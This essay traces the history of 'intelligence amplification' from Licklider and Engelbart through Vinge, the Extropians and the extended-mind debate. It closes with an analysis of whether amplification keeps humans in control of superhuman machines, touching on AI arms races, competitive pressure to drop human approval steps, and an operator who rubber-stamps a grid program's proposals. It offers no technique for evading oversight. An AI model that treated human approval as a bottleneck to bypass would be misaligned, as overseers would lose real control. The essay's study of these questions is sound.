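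The audience stood to applaud Engelbart, but the Los Angeles Times reporter thought his current plans bewildered them, and noted that no corporation had adopted his methods. The reporter also worried that raising an organisation's collective IQ meant letting technology set the pace and making people conform to it. Engelbart tried again with a colloquium in 2000. *Doug Engelbart's Colloquium at Stanford* (Doug Engelbart Institute, 2000) describes ten three-hour sessions that Stanford webcast live, with more than thirty guests. *Guide to the Douglas Engelbart Symposia Records* (Hartwig and Johnson, 2010) dates the sessions from 6 January to 9 March.

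The 1990s circle took up Engelbart's ideas about improving group judgement more than any other part of his program. Drexler, Miller and Hanson all worked on the problem. The approach suited people who expected dangerous inventions and distrusted central authority, because readers could find the flaw in a bad plan without asking an official. A few programmers could also attempt it. Foresight could put CritLink on a server and let anyone try it the same day, whereas Engelbart's users needed months of training. The circle already had reasons to care about criticism, mostly from Popper, so Engelbart mainly gave it a respected predecessor and a memorable example, the pencil tied to a brick, rather than a new idea.

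Even that much did not reach Yudkowsky, whom Hanson's use of Engelbart took by surprise in 2008.

### What would show that Vinge had read them

Vinge died in 2024, so new evidence would have to come from his papers or from people who knew him. A letter, lecture note or course reading list from before March 1993 would be enough if it named one of the texts, and didn't just mention Engelbart as the inventor of the mouse. Vinge thanked John Carroll at San Diego State and Howard Davidson at Sun Microsystems for discussing the draft of his essay. A note from either of them on the draft referring to Engelbart would show that Vinge had at least received the reference.

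Evidence could also come from a detail in Vinge's published work that is too odd to be a coincidence. Miller's article, for example, mentions tying a pencil to a brick, which would identify its source even without the citation. Vinge's essay has no such detail. It resembles the older texts only in general ideas, such as close partnership, better interfaces and teams that outperform their members, and a computer scientist who taught networking could have arrived at any of these independently.

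One passage suggests fairly strongly that Vinge had not read Licklider. In it, Vinge looked for people who had foreseen the singularity, wrote that very few had in the 1950s, and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann and then Good. He was not satisfied with von Neumann, who seemed to him to mean ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds. Licklider's 1960 forecast of an interim partnership followed by machines that outthink people was much closer to what Vinge needed, and it would also have given him a respectable precedent for IA.

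## How "augmentation" came to include changing the thinker

Licklider could have given Vinge a precedent for only part of what Vinge meant by IA. Licklider and Engelbart wanted to equip the thinker, that is, to increase what a person can do with the help of tools, notations, methods and other people. By the 1990s, writers were using the same vocabulary for changing the thinker. That can mean raising native intelligence, so that the person does better even without that help, or altering other aspects of the mind, such as moods and desires.

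A calculator helps a bookkeeper add faster only while she has it with her. A drug that improved her memory would still work in an exam room where she had only a pencil. Another drug might leave her memory unchanged but make her bolder, and she might give up bookkeeping. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who studied neuroscience and computing, distinguished between these two drugs' effects on his *Intelligence Amplification* web page in 2000. He listed raising people's mental abilities and changing their personalities or habits of thought to suit their ideals as separate goals.

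Engelbart had said that he did not use the term to mean raising native intelligence. Vinge's list of intelligence amplification (IA) projects begins with work that clearly respects that limit, but by the end it includes attempts to raise native intelligence.

### Vinge's projects in order

Vinge first proposed teams of people and programs for problems that researchers usually leave to machines. His example was hill-climbing, in which a program makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that improve it. The program can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. Vinge thought that good displays and controls would let human intuition help. He then proposed merging the computer's graphics more fully with the artist's taste, and admitting teams of a person and a computer to chess tournaments.

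He went on to discuss interfaces that would free people from sitting at a desk, and decision-support software. He thought this software was too much like an oracle, and wanted the user to guide the program as well as learn from it. For office networks, he proposed treating a working group as a "combination organism", with new rules of order to keep meetings on topic and separate people's expertise from their egos. He ended with the Internet, which he saw as the fastest-moving project.

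Engelbart could have endorsed nearly all of these projects, and his laboratory had built early versions of some of them. Vinge himself marked a break here, writing that the projects so far suited the computer science departments of the day but that there were "other paradigms".

Vinge proposed composite systems that would rely on living things for whatever engineers did not yet know how to build. He then turned to artificial limbs, with devices to pass signals from nerves to silicon, and to slow links directly into the brain. He thought even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. If an average English word and the space after it take about 48 bits, that is 125 words a minute, a little slower than ordinary speech. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous web of electrodes, placed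 very precisely. Adding to the brain's existing paths would be much harder still. He therefore suggested working with animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the hardware and perhaps develop extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

None of Engelbart's projects involved surgery, but surgery does not always change the thinker. The stroke patient would use her link to say what she already thought, and a feed into the optic nerve might just be a very good screen. Vinge clearly described a different thinker only in the case of the embryos.

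Vinge had joined the two kinds of project near the start of the essay by writing that interfaces might become "so intimate that users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". When he discussed intelligence tests, he credited the top marks to the team of a Ph.D. and a workstation, much as Engelbart credited the amplified intelligence to the whole system. But when the interface was close enough, Vinge credited the intelligence to the user. Interfaces can be more or less close, so a keyboard, a portable computer, an electrode and hardware in a growing brain all fall on one scale, with no obvious place to stop.

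Vinge gave no argument for treating better access to a computer as greater intelligence in its user. A president whose chief of staff answers every question instantly is well informed, but she is not more intelligent unless she can absorb and use the answers. The same might be true of someone with a faster connection to a computer.

Vinge broadened the term further. In 1993 he listed improving the human intellect through biology as a separate route from networks and interfaces. In his 2005 talk, he used "IA" to cover both the "radical endpoint" of interface research and an outcome of bioscience.

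### Self-transformation among the Extropians

The Extropians had proposed changing the thinker at least seven months before Vinge's NASA paper. In the version of *Extropian Principles* dated 7 August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, More called for greater intelligence and the removal of biological and psychological limits. A later version, reposted in 2024, uses Engelbart's word in its call for "biological and neurological augmentation along with emotional and psychological refinement".

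Max More wanted people to become a different kind of being. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s to mean "man remaining man but transcending himself". According to the *Transhumanist FAQ*, More used it to mean a change from human to posthuman. He compared the ideal Extropian to Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, but *The Extropian Creed* notes that he added that this figure would be benevolent and not a "plunderer".

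Extropians mostly experimented with cheaper methods. When Yudkowsky complained in January 1997 that only the occasional Extropian wanted to improve his mind, More (1997), in *Algernon's Law vs. Einstein's Experience*, replied that boosting intelligence was part of the printed definition of "extropy". The programmer Hal Finney supported More in *Cognitive Extropians* (Finney, 1997) by listing what people had discussed over the years, including flashing-light devices, "smart drugs", mental disciplines, the constructed language Loglan and Yudkowsky's own proposals for altering the brains of growing children. Loglan's inventor had meant it to test Whorf's hypothesis, on which Engelbart had built, so some Extropians were still interested in language as a means of augmentation.

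Alexander Chislenko, a Russian-born writer on technology, arrived at the idea of changing the thinker by considering tools. *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* (Chislenko, 1997) defines technology as anything intentionally designed, even if it involves no physical object. By that definition, a learned concept is as artificial as a shovel. He called a person with external devices a "fyborg", or functional cyborg, and his lecture notes a "functional implant", because they lay outside his body but did part of the work of lecturing. He also imagined a filter that would highlight a reader's name on a page too briefly for her to notice the highlighting. She would seem to spot her name unaided, though an outside program had found it.

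Chislenko expected most augmentation to stay outside the body for a while, because the body has no clean internal connections for engineers to use. But he thought identity would become fluid as people swapped parts, skills and goals. Someone might undergo "death forward", a change so great that the old identity is lost although nothing has died. He thought separate identities might dissolve in the distant future.

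Sandberg covered the whole range in a talk at an Extropian conference in 1997. Sandberg, in *Amplifying Cognition*, sorted the methods by whether they are hardware or software and by whether they lie inside or outside the person:

| | Inside the person | Outside the person |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Mnemonics, study techniques | Databases, search agents, mathematics programs |
| Hardware | Drugs, bionic implants | Paper, wearable computers |

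He said the borders were blurred and the scheme was mainly a convenience. He called paper and ink the most powerful amplifier known, and wondered why anyone would have dangerous neurosurgery if a good wearable computer would do. Memory drugs showed some promise, including in healthy young people, but the right dose and timing varied, and too much made memory worse. He knew of no data showing that any drug raised intelligence or creativity.

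Yudkowsky went furthest towards surgery. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced two web pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth", one of which was a guide to neurosurgical enhancement. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) held that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The usual reasoning is that if a small change made people cleverer without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have found it. He accepted that an enhanced person would have drawbacks, and offered instructions for producing one who was good at creative design and causal analysis.

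By the time he wrote *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky had lost confidence in human enhancement as a route to the singularity. He explained that enhancement takes years and has to begin in infancy to be truly effective. An enhanced person must also grow up and invent better enhancements before the next round can start, whereas an AI might improve itself directly. He thought a few enhanced specialists might write the last lines of the AI's program, but that the singularity would come from AI. His later *The Plan to Singularity* also treats AI as easier to develop. He has since returned to human enhancement, and tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) cites him as one of its leading advocates.

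### Brooks and the toolsmiths

Others kept using "intelligence amplification" to mean giving the thinker tools. Frederick Brooks, who had led IBM's System/360 project, moved to the University of North Carolina in the mid-1960s. According to a recollection in *Communications of the ACM*, he told an administrator there that he was in the intelligence amplification business, and asked who on campus would benefit most from having their intelligence amplified.

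Thirty years later, Brooks (1996) made the same case in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, arguing that "IA > AI", meaning that at any given level of technology, a machine and a mind together can beat a machine that imitates a mind and works alone. If a computer ever beat the world chess champion, he wanted to see the champion play it again with a good computer tool, and he would bet on the pair. He thought the goal of replacing minds had sent his discipline in the wrong direction.

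Like Vinge, Brooks wanted much faster channels between people and machines, but his ran through the ordinary senses. His group let chemists feel the forces between molecules through a mechanical handle, so they could fit one molecule into another up to twice as fast. For communication from person to machine, he suggested speaking and pointing. He judged a tool by whether its users succeeded with it, and counted one of his own as a success when senior professors chose to use it for their own research. He thought a full professor would not put up with the "crummy tools" that a doctoral student will use to finish a thesis.

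Some Extropians shared this idea. On 31 December, Witham (1996) told the Extropians list in *Better tools for people to use* that ordinary programmers were doing the real work of AI by organising knowledge so that computers could handle it. Another member wanted this work to focus on letting users build their own systems.

### Cyborgs, LSD and est

Some researchers in the 1960s already wanted to alter people as well as improve their tools, before the 1990s interest in better brains. In September 1960, the year of Licklider's paper, the scientist Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg". *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) proposed altering astronauts' bodies to suit space. They compared carrying a bubble of air from earth to a fish taking a little water along to live on land.

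Their cyborg was a person with added devices that regulate the body without conscious attention. One such device already existed, a capsule under the skin that could release 0.01 millilitres of a drug a day for 200 days. If it were linked to a sensor, it could keep blood pressure at whatever level the conditions required. These changes to the body were meant to free the astronaut from tending his own life support, so that he had more time to "explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

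Other items in the plan did affect the mind. Drugs would keep astronauts awake and alert for weeks, and hypnosis might also be used. An astronaut having a psychotic episode might refuse medication because he did not think he was ill, so Clynes and Kline suggested that a crewmate or someone on earth should be able to trigger the injection. Clynes later counted a cyclist as a cyborg, according to a New York Times article reposted to the Extropians as *MEDIA: Cyborgs in the NYTimes*. He came to imagine deep genetic changes and even separating the mind from the body, but believed none of this would change the human essence.

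Engelbart's circle tried to improve thinking with LSD. In March 1961 Myron Stolaroff, an engineer deeply impressed by the drug, set up the International Foundation for Advanced Study in Menlo Park. James Fadiman, a psychologist on the staff, recalls in the Psychedelic Library that his team wanted to find out whether LSD, which was then legal, could improve rational and analytical thinking. A chapter on the drug's influence (Synergetic Press, 2013) lists Engelbart among Fadiman's first subjects and among the engineers whose creativity it enhanced.

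The other accounts are less flattering. According to *Tech Visionaries and LSD*, which summarises a 2005 book by John Markoff, Engelbart got little from his first, very low dose. The second time, he thought of a toy to help toilet-train boys. Bunk describes the toy as a miniature water wheel that spun when a boy urinated on it, and reports that Engelbart stared at a blank wall for hours in the same session. The foundation's own figures don't show whether LSD helped anyone solve problems. In its first study, 83 per cent of 153 subjects said the experience had helped their personal development, but that doesn't measure how well they could think.

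Engelbart delivered his report in October 1962, and Fadiman was still a new member of staff that December. The report's remark that some projects might allow "special drugs" therefore probably came before Engelbart's own LSD sessions, so LSD is unlikely to have inspired it.

Ten years later Engelbart tried to change his staff through group discussion. Bardini and Friedewald describe how, in January 1972, he divided them into four groups, mixed by age, sex and job, and required everyone to attend a weekly meeting of at least two hours. They talked about bringing up children and their philosophies of life, and complained that Engelbart went off into a corner and hatched ideas. In May one group took an interest in est (Erhard Seminars Training), a self-improvement course that Werner Erhard had launched the previous autumn. Walter Bass, who went to some of the seminars, reported that est's theory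 had "a great deal in common with Augmentation Theory". Engelbart offered to pay half the fee for any staff who wanted to go, and sat on est's board for a time.

Bardini and Friedewald's account of what followed relies heavily on a 1982 book by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, who changed the names and exaggerated somewhat. Vallée later stood by the story in an interview, and other staff members confirmed parts of it. Some people gave up research or moved to communes. Engelbart could have classed est as training, one of his four means. But est set out to change how people saw themselves, whereas training in NLS gave them a skill.

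While Licklider and Engelbart were working on tools, people were also proposing to change the body and trying to change the mind. Engelbart took part in efforts to change the thinker, but they stayed at the edge of his program. NLS worked the same for a user who had never taken LSD or heard of Erhard. By the end of the 1990s, changing the thinker had moved to the centre and shared a name with the tools. Sandberg's page on intelligence amplification lists Foresight's web-annotation software and several guides to smart drugs. Later writers have applied the shared name to earlier work. *Man-computer Symbiosis as a Way of Human Cognitive Enhancement* (2011), for example, places Licklider, Ashby and Engelbart in the history of enhancing human cognition.

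### Paper, notebooks and implants

A woman who has written every day for thirty years can plan an argument under headings in her head because she has done it so often on paper. Skilled abacus users can likewise calculate without an abacus by picturing the beads. In both cases, practice with a tool has changed the thinker. The distinction between equipping and changing a thinker therefore has to depend on what remains when the tool is gone, regardless of what produced it. One tool can do both, since the writer can still plan under headings without paper but cannot check what she wrote last month.

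The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised a harder case in their 1998 article "The Extended Mind". Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers reasoned that something is a belief because of the part it plays in guiding what a person does. In their view, the entry in Otto's notebook plays that part for him, and being outside his skull is not a good enough reason to treat it differently. They concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

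Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry at some earlier time, though they were less sure that this was necessary. Not every book on a shelf would be part of its owner's mind under these conditions. If Clark and Chalmers are right, giving Otto the notebook changed Otto himself, and someone who takes it is damaging his memory as well as stealing his property. Chislenko had expressed a similar view a year earlier, when he wrote that he identified more with his writings than with the bacteria in his stomach. More and Vita-More later printed essays by both Chislenko and Clark in the same part of their transhumanist anthology.

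The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that Clark and Chalmers had mistaken a cause of thinking for a part of it. Otto's notebook can affect his thinking without being part of it, just as the sun warms a sunbather without being part of her body. They also argued that thoughts, unlike marks on paper, have meaning without people having to agree on it. Robert Rupert pointed out that human memory has quirks a notebook lacks. For example, learning a new list of word pairs can interfere with remembering an old one. He thought psychologists could explain everything Otto does by describing a mind that uses a notebook, without assuming a larger mind that includes it.

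Rupert's point seems the most useful here because it draws attention to what memory does besides storing facts. Inga's memory may bring up the museum when she passes a poster, but Otto has to think to look. A program can narrow this gap. Sandberg used a "Remembrance Agent" that continually suggested documents from his own files related to what he was typing. But he still had to read each suggestion and see why it was relevant, and he might have missed a connection that someone who knew the material well would have seen.

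Clark and Chalmers also imagined a player of Tetris, who must fit falling shapes into gaps. He can turn a shape in his mind, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about a third as long. He might also one day have a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers thought most people would count the implant's work as the player's own thinking, and asked why the button should be any different.

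An implant that did a phone's work would raise the same question. It might find an approaching acquaintance's name faster than a phone could, without anyone seeing the owner look it up. If the battery failed, he would be no better with names than before. By that test the implant equips him without changing him, even though fitting it requires brain surgery. A device worn outside the body could change its owner more. Chislenko imagined smart glasses that would hide whatever the wearer thought unworthy of attention. After ten years of seeing only what he already liked, the wearer might have different interests and opinions, and he would keep them when he took the glasses off.

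### Why anyone would want to change the thinker

People gave several reasons for wanting more than better tools. One came up in an exchange on the Extropians' list in January 1997. Sandberg (1997), in *Mental Adaptation*, wrote that his computer had increased his "effective intelligence" by doing complex work he didn't need to understand, and wondered whether brain power was what mattered. A member who signed himself Guru George answered that people still needed a good deal of "native intelligence" to learn such systems and use them well, so they still needed smart drugs or neurosurgery.

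This argument has three premises. The first is that a tool helps only as far as its user can learn and direct it. Sandberg replied that designers could make tools much easier to learn, which is true, but an easy tool can still give a bad answer to someone who asks the wrong question. The second is that people, rather than their tools, are now the main limit. Engelbart thought otherwise in 1962, and both the tools and the problems have changed since then. The third is that people can raise native intelligence by means that work better than schooling. This was the weakest premise in 1997, when Sandberg could find drugs that helped some people's memory and attention but none that made anyone more intelligent.

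Sandberg also made an evolutionary argument in the talk. The brain's limits suited hunter-gatherers, because a faster brain that burned more energy was a disadvantage when food was scarce. People in rich countries have plenty of food, so they could now meet that extra demand. This partly answers Yudkowsky's law, because an enhancement can be an evolutionary disadvantage and still be worth having. But an enhancement can also make some kinds of thinking worse. Sandberg reported that caffeine improves attention but makes people worse at dealing with contradictory information.

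Vinge argued that IA is probably an easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, he wrote, and improving an existing mind should be easier than understanding one well enough to build it. The early projects among his examples do look easy, since programmers were already improving networks and interfaces. The embryo experiments look much harder, and he conceded that the optic-nerve connection would require detailed knowledge of how vision works, the sort of understanding he hoped to avoid needing. If better networks and workstations don't make their users superhuman, only the harder projects might reach that goal.

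More's reason was different, since he valued self-transformation for its own sake. Someone who wants to *be* wiser will not be satisfied with a machine that gives wise advice. In Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he looks forward to posthumans with more refined emotions, such as more joy and less anger, according to each person's preference. This assumes that the person who chooses the change is still there to enjoy it, which seems a safe assumption for a small change in temper. Vinge was less sure about large changes, and asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown for thousands of years could have with the mind it started as.

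### What one word hides

Sandberg had a good reason to put everything under one heading. Drugs and mental training seem to act on different systems, so combining them might help a person more than using either alone, and a researcher who studied only one would miss this. Max More also used "technology" broadly enough to include organisations and psychological methods, so he was closer to Engelbart than his talk of posthumans suggests.

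People can agree that intelligence amplification works and mean different things by it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, observe that external hardware and software already give people abilities that in many respects far exceed those of biological brains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* defines "strong" amplification as creating many people whose mental abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so a world of eight billion has roughly a 1 per cent chance of containing even one. Intelligence amplification in the first sense has been a great success for thousands of years, but in the second sense it has hardly begun. Someone who cites the computer's success as evidence that changing the brain will work is switching between the two meanings.

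Consent also differs between the two kinds of augmentation. An office worker who dislikes a new program can complain, use it badly or find another job. A child whose parents had arranged for surgeons to alter his brain in infancy, as Yudkowsky's method required, would have no say and could never become the person he would otherwise have been. Even an adult who agrees to a change in temperament may later approve of it only because the change altered how he judges it.

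Engelbart designed his system for users who had their own purposes, and Licklider also expected people to set the goals. Improving a user's memory might leave those purposes alone, but changing the user's desires could replace them, even though the same person would still be using the computer.

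## The claim that amplification keeps humans in charge

Many people who look forward to a singularity think of intelligence amplification (IA) as a "safe and comforting path" to it, as Vinge (2010) observed in his notes for a talk to AI researchers. They reason that someone whose intelligence grows along with the technology might find the singularity no harder to follow than earlier technological revolutions. But a passenger can follow a route perfectly well without steering. Whether amplification would keep people in charge depends on what being in charge involves, and it can mean at least five things:

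- **People set the goals.** A city council tells a planning program to shorten journeys to work, and the program does not pursue some other aim.
- **People judge the results.** The councillors can tell a good plan from a bad one, and they can reject it.
- **People keep pace with events.** The councillors understand one plan before they have to decide on the next.
- **The most capable minds are human in origin.** The best planner in the city is an enhanced person and not a machine.
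- **Power stays widely shared.** The residents can still vote the council out, and the vote makes a difference.

A city can have some of these without the others. The councillors may set the goal and then approve a plan that none of them can understand. If the best planner is an enhanced person who ignores everybody else, the most capable mind in the city is human in origin, but the residents have still lost control.

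### Goals and judgement in the 1960s designs

Licklider assigned people the work of setting goals and judging results, though he committed to their setting goals only for "the early years". He based this division on what people could do better than the computers of 1960. If computers became better at these jobs, his argument would no longer favour leaving the work to people.

Engelbart's system had two main processes, solving problems and developing the person's own understanding, so a program that solved a problem but left its user baffled would have fallen short. He made both processes subject to "human motivation, purpose, and will". As supervisor, the person would watch progress towards a goal, and as policy maker he would look for reasons to change it.

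*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes the two programs as complementary and "arguably competing", because Licklider used a metaphor from biology and Engelbart proposed a project in systems engineering. The programs differ little on who directs the work, but Engelbart's emphasis on understanding gives people a reason to stay involved even when a machine could judge the results well without them. Both men designed the person's authority into their systems, and another designer could leave it out.

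Licklider and Engelbart also wanted people to keep pace, but with urgent problems rather than with superhuman minds. Licklider thought it dangerous for a military commander to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision, so the computer had to work at the speed of the commander's thought. Engelbart wanted people to keep up with problems that were growing more complex and urgent. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, he called people's effectiveness in dealing with such problems critical to the stability of society.

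Licklider and Taylor touched on the sharing of power in 1968 when they warned that only a favoured few might get access to the network, but they left open whether this would happen. Neither Licklider nor Engelbart proposed that the most capable minds should be human in origin, and Licklider expected them to be machines.

In 1993, the best outcome Vinge could imagine was that "humans themselves would become their own successors", and that their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. He hoped that people who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". These people would set goals in name only, since their orders would be carried out only because much greater minds chose to go along with them.

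### Four premises

Anyone who concludes that amplification will keep people in charge needs four premises:

1. Amplification raises human ability as machines become more able.
2. The human part of each partnership goes on setting the goals and judging the results.
3. Machines working alone do not outcompete amplified people.
4. Amplified people do not dominate everyone else.

Even if amplification makes people more able every year, machines can gain on them by improving faster. Vinge pointed out that advances in AI often have uses in IA, and vice versa, so a better program can also be a better tool. But suppose that, on some common scale, amplified people become 20 per cent more able every year and machines become 50 per cent more able. After ten years, the people are about 6 times as able as when they started and the machines about 58 times, so the machines have gained on the people by a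 factor of more than nine. Vinge described a similar limit in 2010, when he wrote that the human side of a network has only a few billion people, however good the connections, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

People may not need to match machines to direct them. A homeowner who could never build a house can still tell that the roof leaks and hire another builder. This works because a leak is easy to see and can be fixed. It works less well when mistakes stay hidden for years or can't be undone. Engelbart also warned that in complex work, planning and supervision may be harder than the work itself, which would make it harder for people to supervise something more able than they are.

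Another reply relies on people's head start. Vinge called humans and their early enhancements "a form of first-mover", able to keep up with the first events of the transition and perhaps to influence them. Any such influence might matter a great deal, but it would not guarantee people a say later on.

### Who would supply the desires

In 2010 Vinge paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin's hopeful picture of how people might keep setting the goals. The computer would be a further layer of the brain, supplying as much processing power as anyone needed, and the organic part would still supply the desires and aims. This is close to Licklider's division of labour, except that the human and the computer are now combined in one brain.

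But people's desires depend on what they believe and which options they notice, and in Brin's picture the computer influences both. Suppose a woman wants to help the poor, and the computer part of her mind compares ten thousand charities and brings three to her attention. She will sincerely want to give to one of the three. The computer has done most of the choosing without overruling her. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy pieces of their egos and merge them. If two people merged half their memories, it would be hard to say whose goals the resulting mind was pursuing.

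Ordinary software raises a milder version of the same problem. In *Symbiotic AI*, Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from systems that users command step by step to systems that users give high-level goals. They ask how designers can keep the user as "the primary agent" while augmenting human intellect. A manager may set the goal of cutting costs, but if the program chooses whether to close the canteen or dismiss the cleaners, it makes the decision that people will care about.

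*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) traces intelligence amplification to Engelbart and considers measuring it by the ratio of machine work to human work. If the machine does 80 units of mental work and the person does 20, the ratio is 4. If the machine does 99 and the person does 1, it is 99. If the person does nothing, the ratio is undefined, because there is nobody left to augment. So people who contribute almost nothing score highest.

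A person who does a small share of the work can still keep control, though. A judge may spend an hour deciding a case that lawyers prepared for a year, and the decision is still hers if she understood the case and could have ruled the other way. Control depends on which work the person hands over. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* distinguishes routine computation, which people can hand over to free themselves for harder reasoning, from evaluative judgement, which they risk losing if they stop exercising it. Licklider's 1957 diary was full of routine work. His case for having a machine plot graphs doesn't extend to having it decide what they mean.

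### The slow partner

A person can also slow down a partnership. Suppose a machine takes nine hours to do a job and a person then takes one hour to judge the result. If the machine becomes a hundred times as fast, its part takes about five and a half minutes, but the whole job still takes about an hour and five minutes. A rival who has a machine judge the result in one minute finishes in about six and a half minutes, roughly ten times as fast. Unless the person's hour makes the result much better, the rival will win contracts or battles.

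In 1993 Vinge used a similar argument against building rules into superhuman machines. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. He did not apply this to human partners, but requiring a machine to wait for a person's approval is also a rule, and it slows the machine down. Governments could impose this requirement everywhere, so that nobody gained by dropping it. Vinge would have doubted this could work, because he thought laws against useful automation merely ensured that somebody else got it first.

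The claim that amplification keeps humans in charge would be stronger if machines always needed people for something. Vinge suggested in 2010 that machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with living things. Even if they did, he thought, superhuman minds should welcome the presence of ordinary humans, since disasters can happen to any being and humans are "the all-purpose backup". This is a reason to expect that people would survive, but not that they would be in charge, because machines could value people as a backup without letting them make the decisions.

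The older writers offer little support for a permanent partnership between people and machines. Licklider expected the one he proposed to end. Vinge reread I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion for a new edition of his own essay and found that Good had also imagined a symbiosis, as an interim step towards the ultraintelligent machine.

### Vinge in 1993

The remaining premise, that amplified people would not dominate the rest, gave Vinge the most trouble. He had hoped that discussing IA would turn up some clearly safer approaches to the singularity, since IA would let people take part in the change. When he looked back over his projects, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they "may give us more options". He found some of them a little frightening.

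One of Vinge's informal reviewers had pointed out that IA for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made people see competition as deadly. He thought much of that deadliness may no longer be necessary, because losers today can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. But an amplified person would still have the old instincts, and a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

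The egalitarian version of IA was an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity, but Vinge noted that people could see even this as a nightmare. He also warned that in a political meeting, groupware "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". If a program keeps every speaker to the agenda, for example, whoever writes the agenda gains power, even if everyone has the same software.

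In the *Whole Earth Review* version, Vinge gave the warning about a sinister elite as his own view and left out the remark about the Internet. When he annotated the essay in 2003, he let the passage on safety stand. But elsewhere in the annotations he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman control arrives within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more than a century. The hard takeoff he feared most would result from an arms race between two states. In the last few hours of the race, they might carry out the equivalent of decades of espionage and surrender all human control and judgement to some very destructive goals. A soft takeoff would leave time to plan and experiment.

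### Vinge in 2005, and Gannis's objection

Two years later, in a talk on how to make a soft takeoff more likely, Vinge was more positive about IA. He said that thousands of researchers were already working on it, and that it might help them keep up as events came close to getting out of control. He granted that this "might not slow the transition", but people could give events "some thoughtful consideration and control". Together with the Internet, IA might also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and offer advice.

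In 1993 Vinge asked whether IA would lead to a safer outcome. By 2005 he was asking whether it would help people cope along the way. The later position is more modest and easier to defend, because someone who doubts that enhanced humans would rule kindly can still want the people watching a dangerous experiment to be as capable as possible.

The claim has weaknesses. Understanding events gives people control only if they can act on it. An engineer may know exactly why a dam is failing and be unable to stop the water. The same tools would also help researchers make discoveries. If IA doubles both how fast they produce new results and how fast they understand them, they are no better able to keep up. For Vinge's hope to come true, IA has to help more with understanding than with invention, or researchers have to use part of the gain to be careful. Vinge did not say why either should happen.

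Vinge then reported an objection from his friend Mike Gannis that resembles Vinge's own worry of 1993. Gannis said that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, which may be suicidal in present circumstances, and that machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. He added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted himself on the chest. Vinge accepted everything except the last part, and said that any analysis of IA should take the danger into account.

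The joke has a serious point, which is that if each person trusts only himself to go first, each has a reason to race, even if none wants to rule the others. The comparison with machines is less convincing. A designer could leave aggression out of a machine, but could also put it in by mistake or deliberately, and the arms race Vinge feared would give states a motive to do it deliberately. Human instincts would therefore make the AI route dangerous too. Evolution also gave people affection and a sense of fairness, which a machine built from scratch would have only if its designers knew how to supply them. Gannis is right that a mind isn't safe just because it began as human, but it doesn't follow that a machine would be safer.

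One of the two ways Vinge suggested to reduce the danger was to encourage public research on IA, since nobody could ban secret military work. A secret laboratory could read everything public researchers published while hiding its own results, so public research would not remove its lead, but it could make the lead matter less. If the laboratory has 20 useful results of its own and public researchers have none, nobody else can match it. If they have published 100, the laboratory has 120 and its opponents have most of them. Public research would also make everyone, including the laboratory, more capable sooner.

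The other was to let as many people as possible benefit from IA. Vinge said this was not only a matter of democracy and freedom. He regarded humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and thought technology could draw on it bit by bit. Wide access is a good answer to the fear of a small elite, but a weaker one to Gannis, who feared instincts that nearly everybody has. Suppose one person in a million would use greatly amplified abilities to do terrible harm. A group of a hundred amplified people would almost certainly not include such a person, but a hundred million would include about a hundred. The other amplified people might be able to stop them, depending on whether those abilities make attack or defence easier. Vinge did not discuss this in the talk or return to the nightmare of a waking Internet.

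Access to AI also differs from control over it. *Participatory AI* (2025) traces the tradition of intelligence augmentation to Licklider and Engelbart, and objects that current calls to augment people rather than replace them treat people as end users, not co-designers. It argues that better explanations and easier interfaces don't settle who should control the development of AI and for whose benefit. Engelbart's staff could rewrite NLS when they disliked it, but most people who use an AI system can't change it that way. Giving everyone an account would therefore leave its makers with most of the power.

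By 2010 Vinge's main consideration had become how quickly IA happened. He still thought humans "naturally bloody-minded" and did not expect an abrupt, extreme form of IA to be especially safe. But IA could also proceed gradually, and he hoped that gradual IA, along with networks of people and computers, would let "something like humanity" guide further progress.

### An operator who approves what she cannot check

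Imagine an operator who controls a regional electricity grid with the help of a program. During her eight-hour shift, the program proposes 200 actions, such as opening a line or starting a power station, and it carries them out only if she approves. Checking a proposal carefully takes six minutes, so checking all of them would take 20 hours. She can properly check at most 80, and she approves the rest because the summary on her screen looks reasonable.

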